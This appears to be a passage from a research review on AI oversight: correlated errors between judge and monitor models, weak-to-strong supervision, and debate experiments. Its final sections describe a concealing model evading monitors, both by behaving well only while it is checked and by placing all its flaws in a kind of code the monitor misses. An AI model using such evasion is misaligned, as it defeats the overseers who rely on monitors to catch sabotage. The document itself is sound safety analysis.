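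Goel and colleagues then had nine judges, which were not given the correct answers, grade free-text answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that would give the same wrong answer itself tends to mark it correct.

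The similarity between student and supervisor also affects training. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor, presumably because the supervisor knew things that they didn't. Choosing a supervisor only by its effective compute would ignore this effect.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so developers can't expect the problem to go away as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds more overlap in errors between models that share a developer or base architecture. This overlap is a concern for trusted monitoring, because the most convenient monitor is often the developer's own smaller model.

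*CritICL* (2026) compared the kinds of mistakes made by Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Seven of the ten most common kinds were the same, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.79. Models can make the same kinds of mistakes without failing on the same questions. The overlap lets a developer use a small model to anticipate where a larger one will go wrong, but it is also a reason to test a small monitor on the shared kinds of mistakes.

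Monitors from other companies may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three forecasters with that correlation reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Earlier work typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, though differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. Forecasting also differs from code review because even a careful forecaster can't foresee some outcomes.

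### Honest mistakes and deliberate concealment

None of these designs directly measures how well a monitor would catch a model that is hiding something. In the training experiments, the student has no reason to hide anything. It falls short because its labels are wrong or it learns the wrong lesson from them. Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, which people won't have for work they can't check. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model happens to learn the right behavior, someone has to verify this with a better source of truth than ordinary human supervision. A model that recognized such a check could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

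In debate and consultancy, some models argue for false answers, so these experiments test whether a judge can resist persuasion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. That is closer to concealment, but the judge still knew which claim to examine. A monitor looking for sabotage may have to find one bad change among thousands without knowing whether there is one.

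The models may also have been bad at arguing dishonestly. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had trained all the debaters to be honest, among other things, which may have weakened the side defending the wrong answer. The researchers only prompted the models to debate, and training them to win could produce better arguments for false claims.

A concealing model can also choose when to act. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters argued for statements that the researchers had assigned, so the results describe average performance, not the worst case. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of flaws spread evenly over many kinds of code, but misses every flaw in one kind that makes up a tenth of the total. A model that discovers this can put all its flaws in that kind of code, and the monitor will catch none of them, even though the monitor's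 effective compute and average score across all kinds of code are unchanged.
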